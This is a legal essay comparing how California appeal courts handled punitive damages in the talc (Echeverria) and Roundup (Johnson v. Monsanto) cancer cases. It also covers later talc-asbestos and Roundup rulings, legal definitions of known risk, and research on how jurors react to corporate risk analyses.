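Scientific uncertainty helps a defendant most when experts with no stake in the product also disagree. The best-known examples are talcum powder and glyphosate, long the main ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup. Researchers and public agencies have studied both for decades and still disagree about whether they cause cancer. Two panels of the California Court of Appeal considered punitive damages over these products a year apart. Both applied section 3294 and asked whether the evidence could support a clear and convincing finding of malice. One panel rejected punitive damages against the talc company, while the other allowed them against Monsanto, the maker of Roundup.

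### The talc verdict

Eva Echeverria used Johnson's Baby Powder on her genital area from 1965, when she was 11, until 2016. Doctors diagnosed her with ovarian cancer in 2007. In 2017 a Los Angeles jury found that the makers had negligently failed to warn her. It awarded $68 million in compensation and $340 million in punitive damages against Johnson & Johnson. It also awarded $2 million in compensation and $7 million in punitive damages against Johnson & Johnson Consumer Inc., the subsidiary that had made the powder since 1967. Echeverria died that September, and her daughter continued the case.

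The trial judge, Maren Nelson, threw out the whole verdict and ordered a new trial. In *Johnson & Johnson Talcum Powder Cases* (2019), usually known as *Echeverria*, the California Court of Appeal upheld most of her ruling. It held that the parent company was not liable at all, because it had stopped making the powder several years before anyone studied a link with ovarian cancer. It also held that a jury could reasonably find the subsidiary negligent, but not malicious.

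The court nevertheless let the order for a new trial stand, because an appeal court defers to the trial judge on that question if the evidence conflicts. A judge may weigh the evidence as a "thirteenth juror" when a company asks for a new trial, but not when it asks for judgment notwithstanding the verdict. Nelson thought the proof that talc had caused Echeverria's cancer was too weak. The family therefore kept the negligence claim against the subsidiary but lost all of the $417 million.

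### Why the talc company was not malicious

The companies knew about the research. A handwritten note on a 1975 letter on Johnson & Johnson letterhead mentioned "the talc/ovary problem". The first epidemiological study of talc use and ovarian cancer appeared in 1982, and more than 30 others followed. In 1997 an outside consultant told an employee of the subsidiary that at least nine studies had found a statistically significant association. He warned that if the trade association kept denying this, the public might see talc makers as it saw cigarette makers, "denying the obvious in the face of all evidence to the contrary". In 2002 a safety director at Luzenac, which supplied the talc, wrote of "fending off" a federal programme's classification of talc as a potential carcinogen. Emails from 2005 and 2006 refer to a project to "defend talc" and to "helpful" scientists whom the writers wanted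 on official reviews.

The consultant's letter is less damaging than its comparison with cigarettes suggests. He thought the industry had "powerful, valid arguments" and advised it to drop an inaccurate claim and say instead that the results were ambiguous and inconsistent, which it could defend.

The court accepted that a jury could see the subsidiary's response as aimed solely at avoiding a finding that talc causes cancer. But it pointed out that nobody had conclusively established that genital use of talc causes ovarian cancer. In 2006 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, rated such use "possibly carcinogenic to humans". Its experts thought a causal explanation credible but could not rule out chance or bias. The National Cancer Institute, a U.S. government body, listed talc as a risk factor in 2014 and 2015, then decided in 2017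 that the weight of the evidence did not support an association.

Echeverria's own witnesses made the dispute look genuine. Jack Siemiatycki, who testified that talc can cause ovarian cancer, had chaired the IARC panel in 2006, when neither he nor his colleagues thought the evidence sufficient. He changed his mind largely because of a study published in 2013, six years after Echeverria's diagnosis. Even in that study, risk rose with the amount of talc used in one analysis but not in another. Annie Yessaian, the experienced cancer specialist who treated Echeverria, told the jury that talc had caused her patient's illness, but she had never advised patients against using it until this lawsuit. Her silence makes it hard to call the company's silence outrageous, although she had far less reason than the manufacturer to follow research on baby powder.

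The court also found no evidence that the subsidiary knew anything about the danger that outside scientists did not. The subsidiary's criticisms of the studies largely matched those of independent reviewers, including IARC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The court contrasted this with *Boeken*, where the cigarette company's public doubts differed from its own staff's conclusions. If disinterested reviewers make the same criticisms as the company, a jury has little reason to infer that the company was lying, unless its files contain evidence that it was.

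Studies published after Echeverria fell ill could not prove what the subsidiary had believed beforehand. They also did little to strengthen her case, since those from 2016 and 2017 found associations no stronger than the earlier ones, and she offered no evidence of a growing consensus that talc causes ovarian cancer. The court contrasted this with *Pfeifer v. John Crane* (2013), an asbestos case in which experts already widely accepted the danger while the company was selling the product.

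The court thought the company might have been negligent, but not despicable, in refusing to accept that talc causes cancer when the relevant experts had not yet accepted it. It added that negligence and malice were inferred from the same evidence. When the evidence of negligence is itself disputed, it is a weak basis for punishment.

The word "conclusive" is the weakest part of this reasoning, because section 3294 does not require experts to have settled a question before a company can consciously disregard a danger. A company can also disclose a disputed danger without claiming to have resolved the dispute, as Luzenac did in 2006 when it began including IARC's rating in the safety data sheets for its talc. *Echeverria* is therefore more persuasive as a ruling that the plaintiff had not proved what the company believed than as a ruling that the company could wait for scientific proof.

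### The evidence against Monsanto

Dewayne Johnson managed the grounds of a California school district and sprayed glyphosate weedkillers there from 2012. Doctors diagnosed him with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, in October 2014. In 2018 a jury awarded him about $39.3 million in compensation and $250 million in punitive damages. The trial judge said she was inclined to strike the punitive award for lack of clear and convincing evidence. After a hearing she allowed punitive damages but reduced them to the same amount as the compensation.

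In *Johnson v. Monsanto Co* (2020), the California Court of Appeal called the question "a close one" and upheld punitive damages. It cut Johnson's compensation to about $10.25 million because the jury had awarded him money for years of suffering he was not expected to live through, and it reduced the punitive damages to match.

The evidence began with a 1983 study that linked glyphosate to kidney tumours in male mice. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drafted a finding that glyphosate was a possible carcinogen. Monsanto obtained permission to re-examine the kidneys and found a previously unnoticed tumour in the control group. A tumour in an untreated mouse made it more likely that the difference between the groups was due to chance. The EPA recommended a new mouse study and designed one in consultation with Monsanto, but the company never carried it out. In March 1985 Monsanto wrote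 that even the start of formal regulatory action would have "serious negative economic repercussions" that the science did not justify.

The missing study left one question unanswered and looks bad for Monsanto, but the company's objection had some outside support. The National Law Review's *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell* (2026) reports that the EPA's scientific advisers found the data equivocal. After receiving another animal cancer study, the agency reclassified glyphosate as showing evidence that it was not carcinogenic.

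The events of 1999 were more damaging. Monsanto asked an outside expert to review four recent papers on whether glyphosate or Roundup damages genetic material, which can lead to cancer. He reported evidence of a possible effect and recommended more tests. That September a company toxicologist wrote that Monsanto wanted to "find/develop someone who is comfortable" with the product's genetic safety and could influence regulators. The toxicologist added that the expert was not yet that person and that "we simply aren't going to do the studies" he had suggested.

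Monsanto later claimed it had run all but one of the recommended tests in its own laboratory, and that the results had changed the expert's mind. Johnson's witness Christopher Portier, a former director of environmental toxicology at a federal research institute, testified that Monsanto had followed only one of the recommendations. The California Court of Appeal left that conflict to the jury. The email is strong evidence that Monsanto was choosing experts for their conclusions, as the tobacco lawyers had done. It is less clear about what the toxicologist believed. He wrote that it would take time, money and studies to "get him there", which suggests he expected reassuring results.

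In 2008 a senior Monsanto scientist learned of a press release about a paper linking glyphosate to cancer. The scientist wrote in an internal email that the company had expected activists to take up the paper and that specialists were reviewing it, then asked, "how do we combat this?" Johnson's lawyers could fairly argue that Monsanto wanted to defeat the research rather than investigate the possible danger, though a scientist who sincerely thought the paper was wrong might have written the same email.

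Monsanto's employees had also secretly contributed to articles that reported glyphosate did not cause cancer. One document described such an article as useful for "future product defense". Monsanto replied that nobody had identified a scientific error in the articles. The court thought the jury could still object to the concealment, which seems right. An article that appears independent is more persuasive than a company's statement, and readers can't take the authors' interests into account if they don't know who wrote it.

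The remaining evidence was weaker. Monsanto had lobbied against an unfavourable IARC finding. After IARC classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen in March 2015, the company met officials from the EPA and other departments. Companies may lawfully argue their case to regulators, and the talc company had done so without being punished. Johnson had also called Monsanto twice to ask whether its product could have caused his illness, and nobody called him back. The court accepted that this might not prove malice on its own but let the jury treat it as further evidence of indifference.

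### Does the difference between "possibly" and "probably" explain the results?

Monsanto argued that *Echeverria* required the same result in its case. The California Court of Appeal disagreed, chiefly because IARC had classified talc as "possibly" carcinogenic but glyphosate as "probably" carcinogenic. According to testimony in the case, the agency puts about 30 percent of the substances it studies in the "possible" category and about 10 percent in the "probable" one. The court also relied on studies that had found an increased risk of cancer from Monsanto's product.

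The dates undermine the distinction. IARC gave its "probable" rating about five months after Johnson's diagnosis. He continued spraying until January 2016, but his lymphoma had already appeared, so under *Echeverria* the rating was not evidence of earlier malice. Johnson could answer that most of the studies the panel reviewed already existed, and his regulatory expert testified that there were "a boat load" of studies on genetic damage by 2005. But that is better evidence of what a careful company would have known than of what Monsanto actually thought.

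IARC also uses the words differently from the courts. Its categories describe how strong the evidence is that a substance can cause cancer. They do not state the chance that it will do so in ordinary use, and "probably" does not mean more than 50 percent. In California, conscious disregard requires awareness of "probable dangerous consequences", so a jury could easily treat the agency's label as if it answered the legal question. (Monsanto objected that the trial judge had written of only a "possible" link, and the appeal court replied that elsewhere she had referred to a "probable safety risk". Another talc case, *McNeal*, took up how probable the harm must be.)

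The contrast between the studies was also smaller than the court suggested. By the mid-1990s about nine studies had found a significant association between talc and ovarian cancer, and one from 1992 included a recommendation that women stop using talc on their genitals. Echeverria's doctor relied on one study in which talc users had more than three times the risk of other women, another in which they had more than four times the risk, and others that found much smaller increases. Johnson's witness Alfred Neugut combined six glyphosate studies and got a relative risk of 1.3, so the evidence against glyphosate was no stronger when measured by the size of the reported risk. If the whole increase is causal, glyphosate caused about 23 percent of the cases among exposed people.

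Official opinion was, if anything, more favourable to Monsanto than to talc makers. When the FDA rejected requests for a cancer warning on talc in 2014, it said only that the evidence was not conclusive, whereas the EPA had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. When Monsanto claimed an overwhelming consensus among regulators, the California Court of Appeal noted that the jury had rejected that claim. But independent experts were plainly divided, and a company that relies on genuine scientific dispute needs to show only that, not a consensus in its favour.

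Monsanto's conduct better explains the different results. The talc record, as the court described it, contained no ghostwritten articles and no expert whom the company found unsuitable because he wanted more tests. The court also found no evidence that the talc company's lobbying had changed IARC's conclusion. Monsanto had concealed its part in some of the literature that scientists and regulators were reading, which made it harder to treat their doubts as wholly independent. The two trial judges had also ruled differently. The *Johnson* court gave significant weight to its judge's approval of punitive damages, and in a case that close, her change of mind may well have mattered.

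### A bar to punishment or a question for the jury

The two appeals draw on different rules about expert disagreement. *Echeverria* cited *Satcher v. Honda Motor Co.*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1995. A motorcyclist who lost a leg argued that Honda should have fitted leg guards. The California Court of Appeal summarised *Satcher* as finding no evidence to support punitive damages, because scientists genuinely disagreed about whether the guards helped, no independent organisation required them, and the industry as a whole had rejected them. Under this approach, a judge who finds a genuine dispute will normally rule out punitive damages rather than leave them to the jury.

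The trial judge in *Johnson* relied on *Buell-Wilson v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 2006 California decision about a woman left paralysed when her Ford Explorer rolled over. She cited it for the proposition that courts have upheld punitive damages despite "reasonable disagreement" among experts. The California Court of Appeal took the same approach. The jury could have believed that Monsanto was sincerely defending a product it thought safe, the court wrote, but did not have to. (*Buell-Wilson* is a shaky precedent, because the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the judgment in 2007 over a separate issue, harm to people outside the case.)

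*Satcher* protects companies from the danger of hindsight. Jurors see the plaintiff and her injuries and have usually just decided that the product caused them, so they may struggle to accept that causation looked uncertain ten years earlier. A rule that judges apply also makes outcomes more predictable, whereas Roundup juries have varied considerably. A Missouri jury awarded John Durnell $1.25 million in 2023 but refused him punitive damages, according to RTTNews' *Bayer U.S. Supreme Court to review Durnell case in Roundup litigation*.

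But *Satcher* concerned a safety device that might not have worked and could have caused injuries. When experts disagree about whether a change would make people safer, a company has a good reason not to make it. A cancer warning on a product that may be harmless can also do harm, by frightening people away from something useful or making them ignore other warnings. That harm is usually smaller than the harm from a dangerous device. *Satcher* therefore gives weaker support to a company that could simply have told customers about the dispute.

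Leaving the question to the jury fits section 3294 better, provided that judges take the standard of proof seriously. Punitive damages under the statute depend on what the particular defendant knew and disregarded. Disagreement among independent experts is important evidence on that point, because it makes an honest doubt more believable. It should defeat a claim for punitive damages when the plaintiff has no evidence to counter it, which is close to what happened in *Echeverria*, but it should carry less weight if the company's files suggest that its managers did not share the doubt.

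### Reasonable positions that the defendant did not hold

Suppose the managers of a company believe their product is probably lethal and sell it anyway. At trial, their lawyers point to respected scientists who thought at the time that it was safe, but whose work the managers had never read. The U.S. Supreme Court has considered versions of this problem in three other fields of law, with different results.

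*Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007) concerned a federal law that allows punitive damages for wilful violations of credit-reporting rules. Safeco had misread the law, but the Court held that it had not been reckless because its reading was not objectively unreasonable. Bad faith would not have changed the result. Applied to product safety, this reasoning would protect the managers, since a reasonable company could have thought the product safe.

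The Court took the opposite approach in *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016), a patent case. Judges may award up to triple damages for the worst infringements. Lower courts had refused to increase damages if the infringer could present a reasonable defence at trial, even one it had not thought of when it copied the invention. Chief Justice Roberts rejected this rule because blame depends on what a person knew when he acted. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), private parties suing on the government's behalf accused pharmacies of overcharging public health programmes by reporting inflated prices. The pharmacies argued that a reasonable company could have read the pricing rules their way. The Court unanimously held that their liability depended on what they believed when they submitted the claims, not on what someone else might have believed.

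None of these decisions controls a state punitive damages claim. They interpret particular federal statutes, and *Safeco* and *SuperValu* concerned the meaning of legal rules. People can comply with an unclear rule only by choosing an interpretation, which is some reason to excuse a reasonable mistake. By contrast, a manufacturer unsure whether its product causes cancer can test the product, publish what it finds or warn people that the question is unresolved.

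*Halo* and *SuperValu* fit section 3294 better, because conscious disregard depends on the defendant's own awareness. Under their reasoning, a scientific position that lawyers discover after the injury does not help managers who believed the opposite when they sold the product. This would matter little in *Echeverria*, because a 1986 company document expressed a continuing belief that talcum powder was safe, and the subsidiary was making arguments about the studies in the 1990s, well before the diagnosis. It could matter much more to a company that has published nothing on the science and whose managers wrote alarmed emails.

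A company with no documented view can still argue that the plaintiff, who bears the burden of proof, has not proved awareness. But it is much safer for the company to rely on a record made at the time than on an expert report written for trial. Monsanto could point to its long dealings with the EPA as evidence of what it thought. The jury had to decide whether those dealings reflected an honest belief or an effort to protect sales.

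### Talc cases about asbestos

Some later talc cases involved a different allegation, that the powder contained asbestos. In *Ingham v. Johnson & Johnson*, 22 plaintiffs claimed that this powder had caused ovarian cancer. A St. Louis jury awarded them $550 million in compensation and $4.14 billion in punitive damages in 2018. The Missouri Court of Appeals cut the awards to $500 million and about $1.6 billion in 2020, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in 2021.

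Nobody seriously disputes that asbestos can cause cancer, so the defence changes when talc is alleged to contain it. Johnson & Johnson denied that its powder contained any, and that dispute is mainly about what was in the talc and what the company's tests had shown. Outside scientists' doubts about ordinary talc help the company much less if it had test results that they had not seen. In *Ingham*, the Missouri court thought the jury could find that the companies knew of the contamination. The decision therefore does not contradict *Echeverria*, which rested partly on the finding that the company had no private information about the danger.

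Mesothelioma cases have also produced very large verdicts. In October 2025 a Los Angeles jury awarded the family of Mae Moore $966 million, of which $950 million was punitive. In December a Baltimore jury awarded Cherie Craft more than $1.5 billion, also mostly punitive. Johnson & Johnson said it would appeal both verdicts. Neither award is a final judgment, and judges often cut or strike awards of this size.

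### Roundup after the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling

Mike Dennis used Roundup at home about once a month for 20 years and developed the same rare form of lymphoma as Johnson. A California jury awarded him $7 million in compensation and $325 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $21 million. The California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in *Dennis v. Monsanto Company* (2025). Monsanto did not challenge the finding of malice on appeal, although it continued to describe the scientific evidence as "conflicting". The decision is therefore weak authority on whether genuine scientific dispute can defeat a claim for punitive damages.

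The trial judge's findings in *Dennis* are more useful. He thought the evidence showed that Monsanto had actively tried to limit research and influence scientific debate. The jury could infer that gaps in knowledge were due to "Monsanto's efforts to suppress it, or at minimum to limit discourse". This resembles Justice Pashman's point in *Beshada* that an industry helps determine the state of scientific knowledge. But Monsanto did not challenge the findings, so *Dennis* did not test how far the company's conduct had changed regulators' views.

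Monsanto's most valuable protection came instead from the federal law on pesticide labels. In January 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear its appeal against Durnell's award. The Court's *Order List* (2026) limited the appeal to whether that law preempts, or overrides, a claim about a missing warning that the EPA has not required. On June 25, in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that a company must use the label the EPA has approved. States may not impose labelling requirements that differ from federal ones, and Durnell's claim would have required a cancer warning that the approved label did not contain.

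Kavanaugh noted that regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agreed with the EPA that glyphosate was not carcinogenic. He also noted that a federal appeals court had vacated the EPA's most recent decision, from 2020. The ruling did not depend on who was right about glyphosate, and the Court did not decide whether Monsanto had acted with malice. In her dissent, Justice Jackson argued that a cancer warning would not conflict with the federal law and that the decision left Durnell "without a remedy", as KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026) reports.

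The Court then sent other Roundup judgments back for reconsideration, including one from Missouri and one from Oregon. On October 13, 2026, it also sent back Dennis's award (Field, 2026, *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*). His $21 million in punitive damages is therefore in serious doubt, even though Monsanto had stopped contesting the evidence of malice. The June ruling also cleared the way for a $7.25 billion settlement of thousands of other suits (Field, 2026, *Monsanto Wins High Court Fight Over Roundup Cancer Warnings*).

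| Case | Jury's compensation | Jury's punitive award | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Echeverria* (talc) | $70 million | $347 million | No punitive damages; new trial against the subsidiary |
| *Ingham* (talc and asbestos) | $550 million | $4.14 billion | About $1.6 billion in punitive damages |
| *Johnson* (glyphosate) | $39.3 million | $250 million | $10.25 million in punitive damages |
| *Dennis* (glyphosate) | $7 million | $325 million | Cut to $21 million, then sent back in 2026 |
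| *Durnell* (glyphosate) | $1.25 million | None | Federal law bars the claim |

A plaintiff who cannot recover compensation for a missing warning cannot recover punitive damages for it either. But the Supreme Court held in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005) that claims over a pesticide's design or inadequate testing do not impose labelling requirements, so federal law does not override them in the same way. Much of the evidence in *Johnson* concerned tests that Monsanto allegedly should have run. Future plaintiffs may try to base punitive damages on such a failure, but they would first have to prove that better testing or a different product would have prevented their cancer.

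## How large a risk the defendant must have known

The talc and glyphosate companies argued mostly about whether they had known of a danger. A company can also admit that it knew of a danger but argue that it was small. Almost every product has some chance of killing someone, so a court that punishes conscious disregard has to decide roughly how large the known risk must be.

### The chance of harm and the proof of knowledge

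Lawyers can easily confuse the chance of harm that the defendant believed in when it acted with the jury's confidence that the defendant held that belief. The requirement of clear and convincing evidence sets how confident the jury must be. How high a chance of harm the defendant must have believed in depends on how each state defines the wrong, such as malice in California or gross negligence in Texas.

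Suppose an engineer writes in a memorandum that a product has a 5 percent chance of causing a fatal accident. The chief executive writes "agreed" on it and approves the product, and nobody disputes any of this at trial. Then q is close to 1 and p is 0.05. The plaintiff has easily met the standard of proof, but she may still lose if the state requires awareness that harm is probable, because she has proved only that the chief executive believed the risk was 5 percent.

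In a second case, experts persuade the jury that a fatal accident had a 60 percent chance, but no document or witness shows that any officer knew it. A danger that large would satisfy almost any definition if an officer had known of it. The claim for punitive damages fails because q is too low. The 60 percent is the actual danger the experts reconstructed for trial, and p remains unknown.

The jury needs to be confident that p, the probability of harm the managers believed in, was at least as high as the law requires, and q measures that confidence. Multiplying p by q makes no sense, because a juror who is half sure that managers believed in a 60 percent danger has not found that they believed in a 30 percent danger. Suppose jurors think there is a 70 percent chance that the managers put the danger at 20 percent, and a 30 percent chance that they put it at 0.1 percent. If the law required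 awareness of a 10 percent danger, q would be 0.7, and jurors could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough to make the fact "highly probable". If the law required awareness of a 50 percent danger, q would be zero.

If a manager wrote that a product had a one in three chance of causing cancer, the jury can be sure she believed this, even though she was unsure whether the product caused cancer. Defendants are therefore mistaken if they argue that they were free to ignore a danger until the science itself was clear and convincing.

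### What an average of experts leaves out

Suppose that ten qualified experts have published estimates of the chance that a product will cause a disaster. Five say 0.1 percent and five say 20 percent, so the average is 10.05 percent. A plaintiff might want to tell the jury that experts put the chance at about 10 percent, although none of the ten gave that estimate.

The average also fails to show what the defendant believed. Managers who agreed with the first five experts would have put p at 0.1 percent, those who agreed with the others at 20 percent, and those who trusted all ten equally at about 10 percent. Some managers may never have read any of the estimates. The plaintiff needs evidence of what the managers believed, such as an internal forecast or an application for insurance.

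The estimates are still useful evidence if the managers knew about them. A manager who had read that half the experts put the danger at 20 percent would need a reason to be confident that it was 0.1 percent. If she can point to one she wrote down at the time, q falls. If she never gave a reason, a jury may suspect that she chose the lower figure because it suited her.

### Four definitions of the risk

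States describe the required risk in different words. New Jersey and Texas define it by statute. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's newer summary of injury law, gives a general definition of recklessness that a court may use when it considers punitive damages.

| Rule | Risk the defendant must have known about | Does the definition weigh the size of the harm? | Does it weigh the cost of a precaution? |
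|---|---|---|---|
| California, malice | "probable dangerous consequences" | No | No |
| New Jersey, wanton and willful disregard | "a high degree of probability of harm to another" | No | No |
| Texas, gross negligence | "an extreme degree of risk, considering the probability and magnitude of the potential harm" | Yes | No |
| Restatement (Third), recklessness | A risk that makes the burden of a precaution "so slight" by comparison that omitting it shows indifference | Yes | Yes |

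If a company knows its product has a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people and a 99 percent chance of killing nobody, the expected number of deaths is 100. If the proof of what the company believed is also overwhelming, only the probability of harm is in dispute.

Under California's phrase, the company has a good defence, because deaths were improbable. A plaintiff could reply that the company certainly exposed people to danger, and that this exposure was itself a dangerous consequence. In the 2020 Roundup appeal, the court accepted a trial judge's reference to a "probable safety risk", which could mean a risk that probably exists rather than an injury that will probably happen. If that is the test, a known 1 percent chance of disaster might meet it. The plaintiff would also have to prove despicable conduct, and the number of lives at stake would surely influence the jury on that point.

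New Jersey's definition is harder for the plaintiff to meet. One percent is not a high degree of probability on any ordinary reading, and the definition does not lower the required chance when the possible harm is greater, so a company that knew of a 1 percent chance of killing a million people would have the same defence.

In **Texas** the plaintiff has a much better argument, since jurors must consider how bad the harm could be as well as how likely it is. The company must also have had actual awareness of the risk. The company would cite *Transportation Insurance Co. v. Moriel*, in which the Supreme Court of Texas held in 1994 that a remote possibility of injury is not an extreme risk. Two Texas juries could easily differ on whether a 1 percent chance is remote when 10,000 lives are at stake.

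Under the Restatement (Third), how large the known risk must be depends on what the company could have done to reduce it. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), the economist W. Kip Viscusi reports that American transportation policy then used a value of $9.1 million for preventing one death. At that value, preventing 100 expected deaths is worth $910 million. A $1 million test that would have halved the danger would therefore have had a benefit of about $455 million, and skipping it looks like indifference. If the only precaution was to abandon a medicine that saves thousands of lives a year, selling it was probably not reckless. The Restatement's definition of recklessness also covers a person who knows facts that would make the risk obvious to someone else in her position, so the plaintiff may not have to prove that the company had quantified the danger.

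The first two definitions treat dangers very differently even when the expected harm is the same. Suppose another company sells its product to 10 million customers, each of whom has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from it. The expected number of deaths is again 100, but it is practically certain that someone will die. A New Jersey plaintiff could argue that the company knew of a near certainty of "harm to another". The company would answer that no individual customer faced much danger. If courts always added up the risk across customers, every large maker of cars or ladders would know of a high probability of harm, and courts would have to rely on the other parts of the test to separate the guilty from the innocent. But if courts never did so, a company could sell a product it knew would kill about 100 people and still not meet the test.

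### Asbestos in Old Spice

In *McNeal v. Whittaker, Clark & Daniels, Inc* (2022), two of three judges on the California Court of Appeal struck a $3 million punitive award because the evidence did not show that the company's executives knew injury was probable. Whittaker had supplied talc to the maker of Old Spice. Willie McNeal Jr. used Old Spice talcum powder daily for most of the years from 1958 to 1980, and doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma in 2017. The jury held Whittaker 42 percent responsible for his illness, which came to about $449,000 in compensation on top of the punitive award. Whittaker accepted on appeal that it had been negligent.

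Whittaker knew that some of its talc contained asbestos. It began testing in 1971, and in 1972 a laboratory found 1 percent chrysotile, a form of asbestos, in an Italian talc. In 1973 another laboratory counted 26,850 asbestos fibres per milligram, or more than 700 million per ounce, in a sample from North Carolina, the state that supplied most of the talc for Old Spice. Other laboratories that tested the same set of samples got very different results, and the industry concluded that the method was unreliable.

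McNeal argued that the executives had received repeated warnings that no level of exposure was safe. In March 1976 the Washington Post quoted Irving Selikoff, whose study of insulators had alarmed the asbestos industry in the 1960s, as saying "there is no safe level of asbestos known". Justice Grimes, writing for the majority, doubted that this proved much about Whittaker's executives. The FDA said later in 1976 that it had found no asbestos in the talc products it investigated, and one of its officials had told a reporter that the hazard did not warrant a recall. McNeal's own expert testified that one of the first reports of mesothelioma in a user of cosmetic talc appeared in 1994.

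McNeal did not prove the size of p, the chance that the exposure would cause cancer. If nobody has identified a safe level of exposure, a very small dose may still be dangerous, but its chance of causing cancer could be one in a hundred or one in ten million. Knowing that the powder contains asbestos does not establish which. Maryland's courts make a similar distinction when they ask whether a company knew of a danger to the plaintiff's particular group.

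The California Court of Appeal contrasted Whittaker with John Crane, a seller of asbestos packing and gaskets and the defendant in *Pfeifer v. John Crane* (2013). John Crane understood that asbestos dust endangered workers and knew that its customers used the products in ways that created a great deal of dust. It told its own employees that the asbestos in certain gaskets caused cancer, but told customers only if they asked for the safety data sheet, and put no warning on the products until 1983. Its managers knew that the exposure their customers faced was dangerous, so they did not have to work out whether a trace of asbestos could hurt anyone.

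An earlier case that the court discussed lies between the two. Union Carbide had decided internally that it would be prudent to assume its asbestos could cause mesothelioma, like other asbestos. A company can make that assumption without believing it is probably true. But Union Carbide suggested to customers that its asbestos might be different, and a jury could reasonably punish it for giving them a more reassuring view of the risk than the one it had adopted internally.

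Grimes's distinction is sound, but she applied it strictly. She relied heavily on the 1994 report, as though executives could not think an injury probable until doctors had described it in a user of the same kind of product. Someone who knows that inhaled asbestos causes cancer, and that people are shaking it over themselves every morning, can judge the danger without a case report. Mesothelioma also takes decades to appear, so the lack of reports in the 1970s was limited evidence of safety. The better ground for the decision is that nobody at Whittaker seems to have estimated the danger from trace amounts, and McNeal had no evidence that anyone there thought it was high.

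Justice Wiley's dissent concentrated on a letter that Frederick Roesch, a senior Whittaker executive, wrote to the FDA in March 1976. Roesch wrote that reports in the company's files were based on about 74 samples, "all of which" showed no detectable asbestos. He left out three reports from 1972 and 1973 that had found some, and Wiley thought a jury could call this fraud. Wiley also dismissed Whittaker's defence that it had found only traces. Admitting to a little asbestos, he wrote, would have been like a manufacturer saying that its corn flakes contain "only a little cyanide", and Roesch had left the bad results out entirely. Wiley noted that Whittaker had stopped selling raw asbestos in 1971 because it "didn't want the liability". He added that punitive damages should make concealment unprofitable, so a wrongdoer that gets caught only half the time should pay double when it is caught.

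The majority replied that Roesch had never claimed that Whittaker's tests were always negative, and that FDA staff already knew of one scientist's positive findings. Wiley's argument is stronger here, because an appeal court must read ambiguous evidence in favour of the verdict, and a jury could easily conclude that Roesch wanted the FDA to believe that every test had been negative.

Fraud also changes the role of p, because section 3294 makes it a separate ground for punitive damages and the definition of fraud does not require probable dangerous consequences. A company may therefore deserve punishment for concealing a known fact about a small danger, even if it would not deserve punishment for openly accepting that danger. But the statute also requires an intent to injure someone or deprive them of property or legal rights, and Wiley did not explain how the letter proved that intent. His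 comparison with cyanide assumes that the dose was dangerous, which was the point in dispute.

### Companies that put a number on the danger

Whittaker had no risk estimate that a plaintiff could quote. A company that commissions one gives jurors near-certain proof of what it knew. It must then persuade them that the risk was small enough, or the precaution costly enough, to justify going ahead. Viscusi has long argued that jurors punish companies for making the calculation at all.

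Viscusi pointed to two verdicts. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. The company had analysed fire risks and the cost of design changes. In the other case, a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after six-year-old Sergio Jimenez died when the rear door of a Dodge minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had thought the latch posed no significant risk. A better one would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle. Viscusi believes jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a dead child, when they should compare the total cost of the change with the number of lives it was likely to save.

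The Chrysler case is an awkward example for him. Fitting the new latch to a million minivans would have cost $600,000. At $9.1 million per life, that is worth paying for a 7 percent chance of saving one person. On these figures, Chrysler could justify keeping the old latch only if it was about 93 percent sure that replacing it would save no one.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested the idea by surveying almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each considered a car accident in which the company had decided against a safety improvement. Some versions included no risk analysis. In others, the company had compared the improvement's cost with its expected benefit, and the quality of the analysis varied. If jurors followed the economic approach, a sound analysis showing that the improvement cost more than it was worth would protect the company from punitive damages, and even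 from a finding of negligence.

The sound analysis gave the company no such protection, and mock jurors imposed harsher penalties on companies that had done one. According to the abstract of an early version, such analyses made punitive awards more frequent. The published abstract reports only that they did not make awards less likely. Both versions report that jurors awarded more when the company had placed a higher value on a life. They seem to have used the company's figure as a starting point, or anchor, for their own. This is perverse, because a company that values lives more highly will pay for more precautions.

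In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, mock jurors applied negligence rules worst when a large loss had a low probability. A 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths is a risk of this kind. State judges made fewer mistakes about risk than the jurors did. His article *Punitive Damages: How Jurors Fail to Promote Efficiency* found that the size of an award also depended on how the company presented its analysis at trial.

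### Replies to Viscusi

The psychologist MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted the main finding for the sake of argument but doubted Viscusi's view that hindsight bias explained it. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable once it has happened, and researchers show it by comparing people who know the outcome with people who don't. Everyone in this experiment knew about the accident, and Viscusi had no evidence that people who read about a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggested that many people may simply object to trading lives against money. That is a disagreement about values, and calling it a mistake assumes that the economist's values are right.

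Researchers also disagree about whether judges would do better. Viscusi and Reid Hastie concluded from an earlier experiment about a railroad accident that judges were less prone to hindsight bias than jurors. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputed their case for taking the decision away from juries. He obtained the raw data and found that the researchers had told one group to answer as ordinary citizens and another as jurors, so the two groups differed in more than their knowledge of the accident. MacCoun added that the studies compared judges with individual jurors, although groups are somewhat less susceptible to hindsight bias.

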